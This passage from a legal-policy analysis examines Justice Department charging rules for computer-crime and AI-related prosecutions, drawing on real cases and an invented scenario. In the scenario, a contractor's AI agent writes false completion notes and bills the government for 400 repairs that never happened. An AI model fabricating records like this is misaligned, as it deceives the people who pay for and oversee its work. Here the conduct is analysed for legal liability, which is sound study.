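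Some prosecutors also read the law more broadly than others. In 2008 the US attorney's office in Los Angeles charged Lori Drew, a Missouri woman involved in creating a fake MySpace profile to deceive a teenage neighbor. Local prosecutors in Missouri had found no crime to charge. The Los Angeles office argued that Drew had broken MySpace's terms of service and so had no authorization to use its computers, which were in California. A jury convicted Drew of misdemeanors, but the judge threw out the verdict in 2009.

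The prosecution of Aaron Swartz, a programmer and activist, drew the most criticism. Swartz used the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) network to download millions of academic articles from JSTOR, a subscription library, and changed his laptop's network addresses when MIT and JSTOR tried to block it. By September 2012 the US attorney's office in Boston had charged him with 13 felonies, most of them under the CFAA. The office had publicized a possible sentence of decades, but later said it would have recommended six months under a plea deal. Swartz killed himself in January 2013, before trial. Critics said the law was so broad that prosecutors could threaten almost any sentence. Attorney General Eric Holder defended the case in the Senate in March 2013 as a good use of prosecutors' discretion.

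### The 2014 policy

The specialists work in the Computer Crime and Intellectual Property Section (CCIPS), part of the Criminal Division. Consulting them was once optional. An old version of the Justice Manual's section on computer fraud, the Department of Justice's *9-48.000*, described CCIPS as "available to assist" with questions.

Holder made consultation compulsory on 11 September 2014, in the Department of Justice's *Intake and Charging Policy for Computer Crime Matters*. Before charging anyone under the act, prosecutors had to have a "substantive" discussion with CCIPS, which often knew of similar cases in other districts. Holder's stated aim was to help the prosecutor and "promote consistency in the Department in a quickly evolving area of practice". He also advised prosecutors to talk to their district's computer-crime coordinator at important stages of an investigation. If electronic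 evidence was about to disappear, they could secure it first and consult afterward.

Holder also gave prosecutors eight factors to weigh, including the sensitivity of the information, the threat to national security or critical infrastructure, and the effect of a prosecution on the victim. Theft of medical records or trade secrets deserved high priority, but a case about information that was already public might not be worth bringing. A new technique could count in favor of prosecution because it increased the need for deterrence.

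However, Holder didn't take a side on the question that divided the courts. The memo noted that in several circuits an employee who broke a company's access policy might be violating the act. If someone had only broken a website's terms of service, prosecution "may not be warranted". Prosecutors in Florida could therefore still bring cases that prosecutors in California couldn't, even if both consulted CCIPS.

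The memo remained internal until 24 October 2016, according to King & Spalding. The Intercept's *Justice Department Releases Guidelines on Controversial Anti-Hacking Law* (2016) reports that the department released it because of a lawsuit challenging the act, in which The Intercept's publisher was a plaintiff. So for its first two years, the policy could help prosecutors treat similar cases alike, but people outside the department couldn't use it to predict what prosecutors would do.

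### The 2022 revision

The Supreme Court settled much of the disagreement in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a license plate in a database he was allowed to use for his work. The Court held that people exceed their authorized access only when they enter files, folders or other areas of a computer that are off-limits to them, so looking up information they are allowed to see for an improper reason isn't enough.

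The department rewrote its policy 11 months later. The current text, the Department of Justice's *9-48.000*, was still dated May 2022 as of May 2026. Prosecutors must consult CCIPS before charging, as they had to under Holder's memo, but the manual now also covers what happens if they disagree with its advice. If CCIPS objects in a written recommendation that invokes this procedure, prosecutors must inform the deputy attorney general's office before charging, but they don't have to wait for a reply. If the planned charge is "exceeding authorized access", however, they need that office's approval to go against CCIPS.

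So the department reserved its strictest review for the legal theory that had caused the most trouble. The AI task force could similarly accept notice alone for an ordinary AI-written phishing scheme, for example, but ask Blanche to require approval before prosecutors charge a developer over what its users did.

The revision also replaced much of Holder's cautious advice with firm limits. Prosecutors may charge someone with exceeding authorized access only if code or configuration, rather than a contract or workplace policy, divides the computer into separate areas. They must also be able to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. The manual rules out cases over an embellished dating profile or a pseudonym on a social network, two examples the Supreme Court had used to show what the government's reading of the law could make a crime.

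Under these limits, prosecutors couldn't charge a company with exceeding authorized access just for breaking a public chatbot's terms by using ordinary accounts to collect its answers and train a rival model. But if the chatbot's owner sent the company a clear written demand to stop, the department would treat any later access as unauthorized. If an AI agent got into another customer's account while doing a task for its user, and the user didn't know this would happen, prosecutors would have trouble proving the knowledge that the policy requires.

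Seven of Holder's eight factors remain almost word for word. The new one covers good-faith security research. Under it, prosecutors should decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant was testing, investigating or fixing a security flaw, took care to avoid harm, and meant to use the results mainly to make computers safer. Looking for flaws to extort the owner doesn't qualify. It's unclear whether the definition covers somebody who probes a chatbot for biased or dangerous answers, since those aren't obviously security flaws.

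### What consultation achieved

The published policy is the easiest achievement to identify. A security researcher can read its factors before starting a project, and a prosecutor in a small office can see how the department interprets a difficult statute.

It's much harder to show that prosecutors charged different people as a result. When the department announced the protection for researchers, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said it had "never been interested" in prosecuting good-faith research (Marañon, 2022, *Department of Justice Revises Policy for Charging Cases*). Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research* described the protection as a longstanding informal position that the department had now made official. If so, the change reassured researchers more than it restrained prosecutors. According to a law-firm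 analysis on JD Supra, it was unclear how much the department's approach would change, and companies could still sue researchers under the same act. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, called the policy a "good start" (The Federal Docket, 2022, *DOJ releases updated charging policy*).

Counting charges before and after 2022 wouldn't settle the matter. *Van Buren* had already narrowed the law, so that ruling could explain a drop in prosecutions. Consultation may also mainly affect cases that never become public, since nobody announces it when CCIPS talks an office out of a weak charge.

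The Van Buren prosecution began while Holder's policy was in force, so consultation evidently didn't stop the department from pressing a theory that was later rejected. Courts in Georgia accepted the theory at the time, so this isn't surprising. Swartz's prosecutors could probably have brought their case even under the 2022 text, by arguing that the attempts to block his laptop showed he knew he wasn't welcome. The factors would have given his lawyers arguments, such as JSTOR's lack of interest in a prosecution, but wouldn't have decided the case.

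The research protection also allows prosecutors to reject a defendant's claim to have been doing research. In June 2022, a month after the revision, a Seattle jury convicted Paige Thompson of hacking Capital One and taking the data of about 100 million people. The defense had described Thompson as a novice researcher looking for security flaws. Prosecutors pointed out that Thompson had also used hacked servers to mine cryptocurrency.

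Prosecutors have a selfish reason to consult CCIPS. When two offices want the same case, the deputy attorney general's office can choose between them. Under the Justice Department's procedure for such disputes, one factor is whether each office has followed the Justice Manual, including the computer-crime policy, so an office that doesn't consult CCIPS could lose the case. A similar provision would give prosecutors a reason to notify the AI task force even when they would rather not.

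### A policy the department can withdraw

The policy is not law. Courts don't have to follow it, defendants can't enforce it, and the department can rewrite it at any time. The Supreme Court made a similar point in *Van Buren*. The government had dismissed the fear of trivial prosecutions as hypothetical, and the majority replied that Holder's memo said only that prosecution "may not be warranted", not that it was prohibited.

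The department can also drop central review. The National Security Division had long coordinated and approved most national security prosecutions, but under Bondi the department appears to have handed authority over many of them to the US attorneys' offices, according to Jenner & Block's *Bondi DOJ Pivots on Approach to National Security Enforcement*. A new attorney general could do the same with computer crime.

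The best reply is that prosecutors have reasons to follow written policies even when no judge can enforce them. Their supervisors read the same factors before signing an indictment, and a prosecutor who ignores them has to explain why to people who affect that prosecutor's career. Most of Holder's factors for computer-crime cases have also survived three changes of president, while the general charging policy has tended to change with the department's leadership. This may be because hacking is less partisan than sentencing, in which case a policy on AI might not last as long. Publication also helps, because researchers would at least have a chance to notice if the department withdrew their protection and to stop the work it covered.

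This reply works better for prosecutors' everyday decisions than for the rare case that the leadership badly wants to bring. CCIPS can object to such a case, but the deputy attorney general can overrule the objection.

### Comparing the three rules

| | Foreign bribery | Computer crime | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Opening an investigation or bringing charges under the foreign bribery laws | Charges under the CFAA | "AI-related" charges, and resolutions if the task force asks |
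| Duty | Approval | Consultation; notification or approval in some disputes with CCIPS | Notification |
| Who can say no under the rule | The head of the Criminal Division or a more senior official | The deputy attorney general's office, for disputed "exceeding authorized access" charges | Nobody |
| Published charging criteria? | Yes | Yes, since 2016 | For companies only, in part |

The last entry refers to the December compliance guidance. Under that guidance, prosecutors deciding whether to charge a company will consider how well its leaders understand the risks of AI, and unplanned behavior by an AI system doesn't by itself make the company criminally liable, as Smalley reported. This helps companies, but it doesn't help decide which of two people who used chatbots to commit fraud deserves a federal prosecution.

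The computer crime rule suggests that required consultation can make charging more consistent without giving headquarters a general veto. Three features seem to explain most of this effect. Prosecutors can tell when the rule applies, because they know whether an indictment cites the CFAA. They have to discuss the case with specialists who have seen others like it. And prosecutors and specialists use the same written criteria, so the advice depends less on which specialist gives it.

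The AI rule, at least in outline, has only part of the second feature. The task force should see AI cases from all over the country, which would let it compare them, but prosecutors don't have to discuss anything with it. It also isn't clear that the task force has the specialists. CCIPS has decades of experience with computer crime, though its parent, the Criminal Division, has been losing people. In April 2026 Blanche ordered more than 150 of the division's prosecutors transferred to the new Fraud Division, according to *What DOJ Fraud Division Rule Resolves And What It Doesn't* (Day, Feagles and Vrestona, 2026).

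When someone uses AI to break into a computer, prosecutors charging the intrusion under the CFAA must already consult CCIPS, so the new rule may add little beyond another notice. It could make more difference in cases such as investor fraud by AI startups, where the computer-crime policy doesn't apply and the task force would have to supply the expertise and criteria itself.

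## Three AI prosecutions that test which charges are covered

The computer crime rule is easy to apply because prosecutors know whether an indictment cites the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The AI rule can't work that way because crimes involving AI fall under dozens of statutes, most of them older than the technology. Of the three prosecutions below, one concerned contraband AI hardware, another an alleged lie about AI, and the third a musician who used AI to collect royalties. The US attorney's office in Manhattan (the Southern District of New York) brought all three before Blanche signed his memo, so the original charges needed no notice. A prosecutor bringing the same charges today would have to decide whether they were "AI-related".

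### AI hardware as the goods: Liaw, Chang and Sun

On 17 March 2026 prosecutors filed a sealed indictment against three people linked to Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds AI servers. A court unsealed it two days later, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a sales manager in Taiwan, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom the authorities have called a "fixer".

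Prosecutors allege that the three conspired to divert about $2.5 billion worth of American AI technology to China without the required export licenses. A company in Southeast Asia allegedly posed as the real customer. The servers held Nvidia chips, and the indictment names the H100, H200 and B200 as restricted models, as Freifeld reported in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Prosecutors also accuse the group of faking paperwork for auditors and showing them dummy servers with serial numbers they had attached using a hair dryer, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026).

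Each defendant faced three counts, which The Western Journal lists as conspiracies to violate the Export Control Reform Act, to smuggle goods out of the country, and to defraud the United States. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the export count carries up to 20 years in prison.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, the original three and one concerning obstruction of justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). He is due to be sentenced in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and has left the company's board. Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro, which is not a defendant, said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme and that it was working with investigators.

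Sun's plea came five days before Blanche's memo, so the rule couldn't have applied to it. If Liaw made a deal now, the task force could ask for notice, assuming the rule covers cases already under way. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that Liaw's trial was moved from November to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed a grand jury subpoena to Super Micro. That claim needs checking against the docket. If it's right, prosecutors may still be gathering evidence, and they would have to consider whether to notify the task force before any new indictment.

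### AI as the subject of the alleged lie: Albert Saniger

Nate was a shopping app that promised to complete a purchase from any online store with one tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million from investors, partly by telling them that AI made the purchases without human help. In an indictment announced on 9 April 2025, the Manhattan office alleged that the app's automation rate was effectively zero. Hundreds of contractors at a call center in the Philippines allegedly filled in the orders by hand.

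Prosecutors charged Saniger with one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. The SEC sued him separately. According to prosecutors, Nate ran out of money in 2023 and sold its assets, and its investors lost nearly all the money they had put in. These are allegations, and a lawyer citing the case can check the docket for any plea, verdict or dismissal since the indictment.

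If the prosecutors are right, this is an AI case with almost no working AI in it.

### AI as the tool: Michael Smith

Streaming services pay royalties according to how often people play a song. Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, used thousands of automated accounts to play songs he controlled. Federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged him in September 2024 and said the scheme brought in more than $10 million over about seven years.

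Smith needed many songs because the services would probably have noticed if his accounts had played a small catalog billions of times. Prosecutors alleged that he obtained hundreds of thousands of AI-generated tracks with help from the head of an AI music company, and spread the plays across them so that no single song looked suspicious.

The indictment charged Smith with wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and conspiracy to launder money, each with a 20-year maximum. In March 2026 Smith pleaded guilty to one conspiracy count with a five-year maximum and agreed to forfeit about $8 million. The judge scheduled sentencing for July. The plea establishes that Smith conspired to commit wire fraud, but it doesn't prove every detail in the indictment.

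### If prosecutors must prove something about AI

On a narrow reading of "AI-related", a charge counts only if prosecutors have to prove something about AI to win. Saniger's case clearly qualifies, because the government must show that he deceived investors about something that mattered to them, and it alleges that he falsely claimed AI was doing the work.

Smith's case doesn't qualify, because his crime was making streaming services pay for listeners who didn't exist. If he had hired session musicians to record the tracks, the same charges would have applied, and prosecutors could have proved them without explaining where the music came from.

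The rule may not cover the server case, even though the department presented it as an AI case in a release titled *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Export rules restrict these chips largely by computing performance. A jury would have to decide whether the servers needed a license and whether the defendants knew they were breaking the law, but prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that a customer in China trained a model. A server without software also doesn't obviously meet the federal definition of AI, because it can't yet make predictions or recommendations. A prosecutor who applied the narrow reading literally could therefore decide not to notify the task force about this $2.5 billion case.

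Blanche is very unlikely to have wanted that result. When the department launched the task force, the first job it mentioned was to "safeguard critical super intelligence technologies", according to J News Network. A sensible narrow reading would therefore have to include the hardware, and probably also stolen model files and trade secrets about model training.

Even then, it would not cover Smith's case, which may be the one from which a task force on AI crime could learn most. Founders lied about their products long before AI, and an experienced securities prosecutor needs little help with a case like Saniger's beyond working out what the software did. Smith's scheme depended on a supply of songs that would once have been too expensive to produce. If other people are copying it, the task force would presumably want to know soon, but under the narrow reading no office would have to report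 such a case.

The narrow reading is at least fairly predictable, because a defense lawyer could usually tell from the proposed charge whether prosecutors would notify the task force about a client.

### If AI appears anywhere in the facts

On a broad reading, the rule covers any case whose facts involve or mention AI, so all three qualify. The department's public language tends to support this reading. In its December release on compliance, it wrote of "SI misconduct" and "SI-enabled threats" without defining either, and Blanche warned of "new ways in which criminal conduct can occur". Smith's royalties are a good example of what Blanche described.

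The term "super intelligence" doesn't narrow the category, because on 6 October the department told its employees to use it in place of "artificial intelligence" in most circumstances (Goudsward, *US Justice Dept tells staff to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026).

Under the broad reading, the task force would receive many more notices. If, for illustration, federal prosecutors brought 5,000 fraud cases a year and AI played some part in half of them, the task force would receive about ten notices every working day, before counting drug, immigration or child exploitation cases. It would have to sort notices about server schemes from notices about cases such as a landlord who used a chatbot to draft a fake lease.

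Finding out which cases qualify would also take work. To learn whether a chatbot wrote a scam email, agents might need a warrant for the suspect's account records, even though those records would add nothing to the proof of wire fraud. Most case teams would reasonably skip this step and report only the AI use they happened to notice. The task force then couldn't use the notices to measure how common AI crime was, since notices might rise only because agents had started asking about AI.

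A rule that covers every use of AI also creates a problem with authority. If AI is involved in most white-collar crime, prosecutors would have to notify officials in Washington before bringing most white-collar charges. The department's leaders may want that, but it would be a much larger change than the one they announced.

### Drawing a line between the two

The department has used an intermediate test before. In February 2024 Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, announced a drive against crimes committed through AI, including harsher sentences for some of them, according to the law firm Debevoise (2024). In a later summary, the Department of Justice said her instruction covered crimes "made significantly more dangerous by the involvement of AI".

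That wording would exclude the landlord's lease and probably include Smith, if "dangerous" covers financial harm. But it would also exclude Saniger, because AI didn't make his alleged lie more dangerous. It fits the server case badly too. Monaco's test was for sentencing, when the court knows most of the facts, but a case team deciding whether to send a notice may not yet know how much difference the AI made.

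A cruder test is whether the office plans to feature AI when it announces the case. The Manhattan office put "artificial intelligence" in the headline when it announced each of these prosecutions. No office would do that for a drug case in which the dealer had only used a chatbot to correct his spelling. Offices usually draft announcements before the charges become public, so prosecutors could usually apply this test before then.

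| Test | Servers | Saniger | Smith | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutors must prove something about AI | Doubtful | Yes | No | Misses crimes committed with AI |
| AI made the crime significantly more dangerous | Doubtful | No | Probably | Misses lies about AI |
| AI appears anywhere in the facts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Far too many notices |
| The announcement features AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Offices write their own headlines |

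Prosecutors could easily manipulate the headline test. An office that wanted to avoid the task force's involvement could leave AI out of its headline, and one that wanted attention could add AI to the headline of an ordinary fraud case. The test would also cover cases where AI is only the company's line of business, such as a case against a chatbot maker that invents its revenue figures.

A better rule would require notice when someone steals or smuggles AI technology, when the alleged lie is about AI, or when AI substantially increased the scale or harm of the crime. All three prosecutions would qualify, but the landlord's lease and the invented revenue would not. "Substantially" leaves room for disagreement, though the task force could settle many of the common cases by writing a page of worked examples.

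### Different prosecutors, similar conduct

Offices could charge similar conduct in different ways even if they all agreed on which cases to report. These three prosecutions can't show how often that happens, because one office brought them all. They do show how many parts of the department could have a claim to an AI case.

A US attorney's office can charge almost any federal crime committed in its district. The National Security Division focuses on threats such as espionage and the illegal export of sensitive technology. The department's release on the server case quotes both the head of that division, John Eisenberg, and Jay Clayton, then the US attorney in Manhattan. Clayton now chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force. The National Fraud Enforcement Division's core mission is to prosecute people who "steal or fraudulently misuse taxpayer dollars", according to the Department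 of Justice's *Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche Issues Memorandum*.

A hypothetical startup sells a federal benefits agency an AI system for spotting false claims, but workers overseas actually read the claims by hand. The founder has also told investors that AI does the work. A US attorney's office could treat this as another Nate, with the investors as the main victims, and charge securities fraud. The Fraud Division would see the agency as a victim and might charge major fraud against the United States, which usually carries up to 10 years in prison, half the maximum for securities fraud. The National Security Division might focus on the workers' location and look for an export violation if the startup had sent them restricted technology.

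Each choice would be defensible. But the founder's likely sentence would differ, and so might the startup's chance of a settlement.

In her charging policy, Bondi told all prosecutors to charge the most serious offense they can readily prove, which should reduce these differences. But what they can readily prove depends on what they have investigated. A team that spent a year interviewing agency officials may have little evidence about what the founder told investors.

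Day and other lawyers at Gibson Dunn have raised a similar concern, warning that the Fraud Division's overlapping mandates could produce parallel investigations and "diverging viewpoints" among different sets of prosecutors. Other white-collar specialists said that the division was rapidly reshaping the department and prompting more companies to conduct internal investigations, according to Law360's *DOJ Envisions 'Full-Fledged Law Firm' To Combat Gov't Fraud*. None of these lawyers were discussing the task force or AI, but it's a fairly safe inference that companies selling AI to the government could face the same overlap.

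Smith's case shows that large differences can also arise after charging. He went from three counts with 20-year maximums to one with a five-year maximum. Prosecutors can have good reasons for such a deal, such as weak evidence on some counts or the certainty of recovering money. But another defendant with an identical indictment might not get the same offer, and the task force would be entitled to advance notice of the deal only if it asked.

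### Whether notice to a fourth body would help

The task force would be a fourth participant in cases that may already involve three sets of prosecutors, but it could still be useful because it might be the only one that sees all the cases. In early October 2026, for example, prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China, Constantin reported. If the task force were notified of both that case and the Super Micro case, it could compare the proposed charges and ask the offices to explain any difference that the facts didn't justify.

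The task force could also discover that two units were about to charge the same company. Weiss could then raise the overlap with the deputy attorney general, whose office settles disputes over who gets a case.

But a notice sent just before charges would come too late to prevent the parallel investigations that Day and colleagues expect. By then the company might have answered two sets of subpoenas and paid lawyers for both. The foreign bribery rule avoids this by involving headquarters when an investigation opens. The AI rule would have to require notice at a similar stage, and prosecutors would then send many more notices about cases that never lead to charges.

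Charging notices would also give the task force a distorted sample, because they would leave out founders who made claims like Saniger's and faced no charges. The task force would need to know about those founders to judge whether prosecutors are consistent. Some of those cases never reach the Justice Department. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company, had misled investors by claiming that its AI system for drive-through orders eliminated human order-taking, when the vast majority of orders needed human help. Presto settled without paying a penalty, and three months later Saniger was facing two felony counts over a similar claim.

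There may be good reasons for the difference. Presto cooperated and was short of money, the SEC can't bring criminal charges, and prosecutors say that Nate's software did almost nothing. A consistent policy would still have to account for the difference, but the notification rule wouldn't bring the comparison to anyone's attention, because the SEC is a separate agency.

It is unclear what the task force would do when prosecutors know about each other's cases but disagree. If the Fraud Division wants to indict a startup and a US attorney's office would accept a settlement, the task force's opinion won't resolve the disagreement unless it has authority over them or published criteria to apply. The task force might also have its own priorities. Woodward said in December that the department was committed to "furthering American prosperity through the continued adoption of Super Intelligence".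 A startup's lawyers could cite that statement, but it has little to do with whether two defendants who did the same thing should face the same charge.

Some inconsistency may be worth tolerating for now. Courts haven't settled many questions about AI and criminal liability, and if several offices try different theories, judges get more chances to reject the bad ones. But defendants bear the burden of these experiments, and which theory they face may depend on where they live. The argument for letting offices differ is stronger for a developer's responsibility for what its users do than for server smuggling, where the law is comparatively clear.

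Charges brought since 5 November will be better evidence of the rule's scope than any of these older cases. Department press releases usually credit the units that worked on a prosecution, so a release that named the task force would suggest what kind of case the task force considers part of its job. Its absence from a release would prove little, since prosecutors can notify the task force without saying so publicly.

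## A company settlement under the rule, step by step

Companies and prosecutors negotiate in private, so a settlement is easiest to follow through an invented case. In this example, Calder Maintenance has 300 employees and repairs heating systems in federal office buildings. It uses an AI agent, software that carries out a series of tasks with little supervision, to turn technicians' work records into invoices and submit them to the government.

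Calder's managers told the agent to bill every scheduled repair by the end of the month. When technicians missed a repair, the agent wrote a note that they had completed it and sent the invoice. Over eight months it submitted 400 false invoices averaging $25,000 each, and the government paid $10 million for work that nobody did. A billing clerk, who had to approve the invoices in batches, noticed the false notes in the first week but kept approving them because the office was under pressure to meet its revenue target. Nobody more senior than the clerk knew about the false notes.

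### Discovery

In the ninth month, an auditor at Calder compares the invoices with the technicians' vehicle records and tells the general counsel. For now the company makes all the decisions. It should cut off the agent's access to the payment system and hire outside lawyers. It also needs to save the agent's instructions and logs and record which model it was running, because a software vendor may replace the model or delete old logs on a schedule. Without that evidence, Calder will struggle to show whether the agent acted on its own or somebody told it to invent repairs.

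Calder's lawyers will also ask whether anyone complained earlier. Perhaps a technician told the personnel office that the system had recorded him as fixing a boiler while he was on vacation, and nobody followed up. Faegre Drinker's *The Department of Justice Introduces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) advises companies to respond to internal reports promptly and credibly, partly because credit from prosecutors sometimes depends on it.

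### When a company is guilty of what its AI did

A company has no mind of its own, so the law attributes its employees' intentions to it. Under a doctrine the Supreme Court accepted in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), a company is criminally liable if an employee or other agent commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. The employee can be junior, and the company can be liable even if it forbade the conduct.

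In that doctrine an "agent" is a person or organization with authority to act for somebody else. An AI agent is software and has no legal personality. Fraud also requires an intent to deceive, so prosecutors would normally have to find a human who had that intent. At Calder they can point to the clerk, who knew the invoices were false and approved them to help the company meet its target. Calder is therefore probably guilty of wire fraud, even though no executive knew and the clerk didn't invent the repairs.

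Small changes to the facts would give different answers:

- If nobody had noticed before the audit, Calder would probably not have committed fraud. It was careless, but carelessness is not an intent to deceive.
- If a manager had told the agent to invent repairs, the agent would just be a tool, and the manager would be as guilty as if he had typed the invoices himself.
- If the finance chief had suspected the truth and avoided confirming it, prosecutors could argue willful blindness. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court defined this as believing there is a high probability that something is true and taking deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Switching off an alert after three warnings might qualify. Never having installed one probably wouldn't.
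- If a payroll clerk knew who was on vacation and a billing clerk knew what the agent had billed, each would have had only half the picture. A federal appeals court let jurors add up what different employees knew in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), but courts have been reluctant to build an intent to defraud that way.

The department's guidance of 3 December 2026 follows this existing law. Unplanned AI behavior doesn't by itself make a company criminally liable, and Smalley reported that prosecutors will look for willful participation or willful blindness. The agent's behavior was unplanned in the first week, but once the clerk understood it and approved the next batch, Calder's case also involved a person's knowing conduct.

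This approach can be criticized for rewarding companies that remove people from the process. If Calder had let the agent submit invoices without a clerk's approval, nobody would have known they were false, and the company might have avoided a criminal record. It would be reasonable to ask Congress to treat an agent's conduct as an employee's and allow the company to be convicted on that basis, but prosecutors can't adopt that rule through guidance. Software has no intent for the law to attribute to the company, so the rule would allow fraud convictions when nobody meant to deceive. Without it, the government can still sue for the money under a civil law with a lower standard of proof and a broader definition of knowledge.

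The vendor that sold Calder the agent is in a stronger position. Prosecutors would have to show that someone there knew about the false invoices and meant to help, or deliberately avoided finding out. Knowing in general that agents sometimes make things up would probably not be enough.

### Whether to report

Calder's board now has to decide whether to tell the Justice Department. The main incentive to do so is the Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy of 10 March 2026. It is the first such policy to cover all the department's corporate criminal cases except antitrust, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ announces its first Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). The department still listed the policy among its current publications in July.

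According to Manatt's *DOJ's First‑Ever Corporate Enforcement Policy*, the department will decline to prosecute a company that voluntarily reports its misconduct, cooperates, and fixes the problem in good time, unless certain aggravating circumstances apply. The company still has to give up what it gained and compensate its victims, so Calder would repay the $10 million. The department normally publishes these decisions not to prosecute.

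The case team and its supervisors decide whether there are aggravating circumstances, such as especially serious or widespread misconduct, severe harm, or a recent criminal case over similar conduct. A loss of $10 million in public money could arguably count as severe harm, even though only one junior employee knew about it.

A memo from the fall makes this harder to predict. Prosecutors "must place great weight" on whether a corporate fraud involves government programs, among other factors, according to Law360's *DOJ Outlines New Corporate Fraud Enforcement Priorities*. Calder defrauded the government, which would count in favor of charges. But prosecutors in the new National Fraud Enforcement Division should also follow the department's general corporate enforcement policies, according to MLex's *New US DOJ Fraud Division gets marching orders for corporate investigations*. The two instructions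 don't have to conflict, but the board would want to know which matters more when a company reports itself, and prosecutors may not be able to answer before they have investigated.

A report from Calder also might not count as voluntary. The technician may have filed a whistleblower lawsuit, which stays secret while the government investigates, so the department could know about the invoices without Calder realizing it. Appel (2026) reported in *Whistleblower program coming to DOJ's fraud division, McDonald says in memo* that the Fraud Division plans its own program to encourage tips about business fraud, which would make waiting riskier.

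Federal contracts often require the contractor to report credible evidence of fraud to the agency's inspector general. Prosecutors have generally not given credit for a disclosure that a company already had to make to the department. Calder could argue that its duty was to report to the inspector general, not to prosecutors, but its lawyers shouldn't assume this will work. They should probably report to both at the same time.

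The department hasn't said whether companies can make these disclosures to the task force. Until it does, Calder would be safer going to the Fraud Division or the local US attorney's office and sending the task force a copy only if prosecutors suggest it.

The False Claims Act, the civil law against cheating the government, sets another deadline. A court can order double damages instead of triple if the company tells officials everything it knows within 30 days of learning of the violation, before any case has begun, and cooperates fully. Thirty days is little time to work out why an AI agent invented 400 repairs, so Calder may have to report before it fully understands what happened.

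### How prosecutors would assess Calder's controls

If Calder reports, the case team then has to assess the company's compliance program, the policies and checks meant to prevent and detect crime. The December guidance, a nine-page memo, is written for this step. Smalley's account of it gives a good idea of the questions Calder would face.

Prosecutors would expect Calder to explain what its AI was allowed to do, which tools the company used to track and reduce the risks, and how managers learned about incidents and responded to them. They would also consider whether Calder's leaders understood those risks. The department drew on the White House accord of 29 September for the idea that companies need rigorous controls to keep AI working as planned and to find and fix problems quickly.

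Calder would do badly on permissions because its agent could both write a completion note and bill for the repair, which is like letting one employee sign for a delivery and pay the supplier. It wouldn't help much that the company had instructed the agent to obey the law, because under the guidance neither technical permissions nor such instructions are enough to show that a program is effective. The clerk's approval was formally a control, but it failed because the clerk had a reason not to object and nobody checked the approvals for eight months.

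The audit would count in Calder's favor. Prosecutors may give credit for a program that concentrates on the most serious AI risks, even if it fails to prevent a crime. If the program detects a problem and the company promptly fixes and self-reports it, that can "strongly support" a finding that the program worked. Calder could argue that the auditor's discovery shows its program worked, though prosecutors could answer that an effective program would have found 400 fictitious repairs sooner.

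The words "may" and "can" leave the decision to the case team. Smalley's account mentions no fixed discount for good AI controls, so Calder couldn't calculate from the guidance alone what a better program would have been worth. The department also told companies that it may add to the guidance as the technology changes. It's unclear whether prosecutors would judge Calder by the guidance in force when the agent sent the invoices or by the version in force during negotiations.

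Some of this predates the task force. In September 2024 the department added AI to the handbook that prosecutors use to evaluate compliance programs. Prosecutors were to ask whether a company had assessed its technology's risks and how far humans were involved, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Gives Prosecutors AI Risk Assessment Rules for Company Talks* (2024). Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Announces Revisions to Compliance Guidance* (2024) identifies the handbook as a Criminal Division document. The new memo is more specific about agents, but a company that took the 2024 questions seriously should already have most of the answers.

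The department stressed that its December guidance "creates no new legal obligations" and doesn't require any particular technology, testing method, recordkeeping procedure or compliance structure. So Calder didn't break the law just by failing to test its agent. But if prosecutors ask every company how it monitors its AI, a company with no answer will be worse off in negotiations, and its competitors' lawyers will notice. I expect many companies to treat the guidance as a checklist for that reason.

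### Who investigates, and when the task force finds out

The Fraud Division has an obvious claim to the case because the fraud was against taxpayers. The US attorney's office in a district where Calder submitted its invoices could also investigate, and so could the agency's inspector general. The Civil Division would want to recover the money. The regulation that gave the Fraud Division its authority took effect only on 24 August 2026, as Day and colleagues noted, so there is little experience to show how these offices will share a case. If they can't agree on who leads the criminal investigation, the deputy attorney general's office can decide.

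None of them has to notify the task force while they investigate, and charges in Calder's case might not count as AI-related. Prosecutors could prove the fraud with the invoices, the vehicle records and the clerk's messages, without proving how the agent worked. A cautious case team would probably still send a notice, because the agent produced more false invoices than the clerk could easily have produced alone.

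A deferred prosecution agreement would require notice because prosecutors file charges with it. But the enforcement policy offers companies that behave well after discovering a crime declinations and non-prosecution agreements, which don't require automatic notice. The task force would therefore tend to hear about companies that hid their misconduct or refused to cooperate, and miss those that reported it. Stanciuc, citing Nextgov, reported that the task force will write rules for AI prosecutions, and this skewed sample would be an awkward basis for them.

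A charge against the clerk might change this. If prosecutors charge the clerk with wire fraud, they may have to notify the task force, and any useful description of the case would mention Calder. The task force could then ask for notice before prosecutors settle with the company. Calder's lawyers would therefore have to follow the clerk's case, though the clerk, a junior employee, may by then have a separate lawyer and not want to talk to them.

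### Working out the fine

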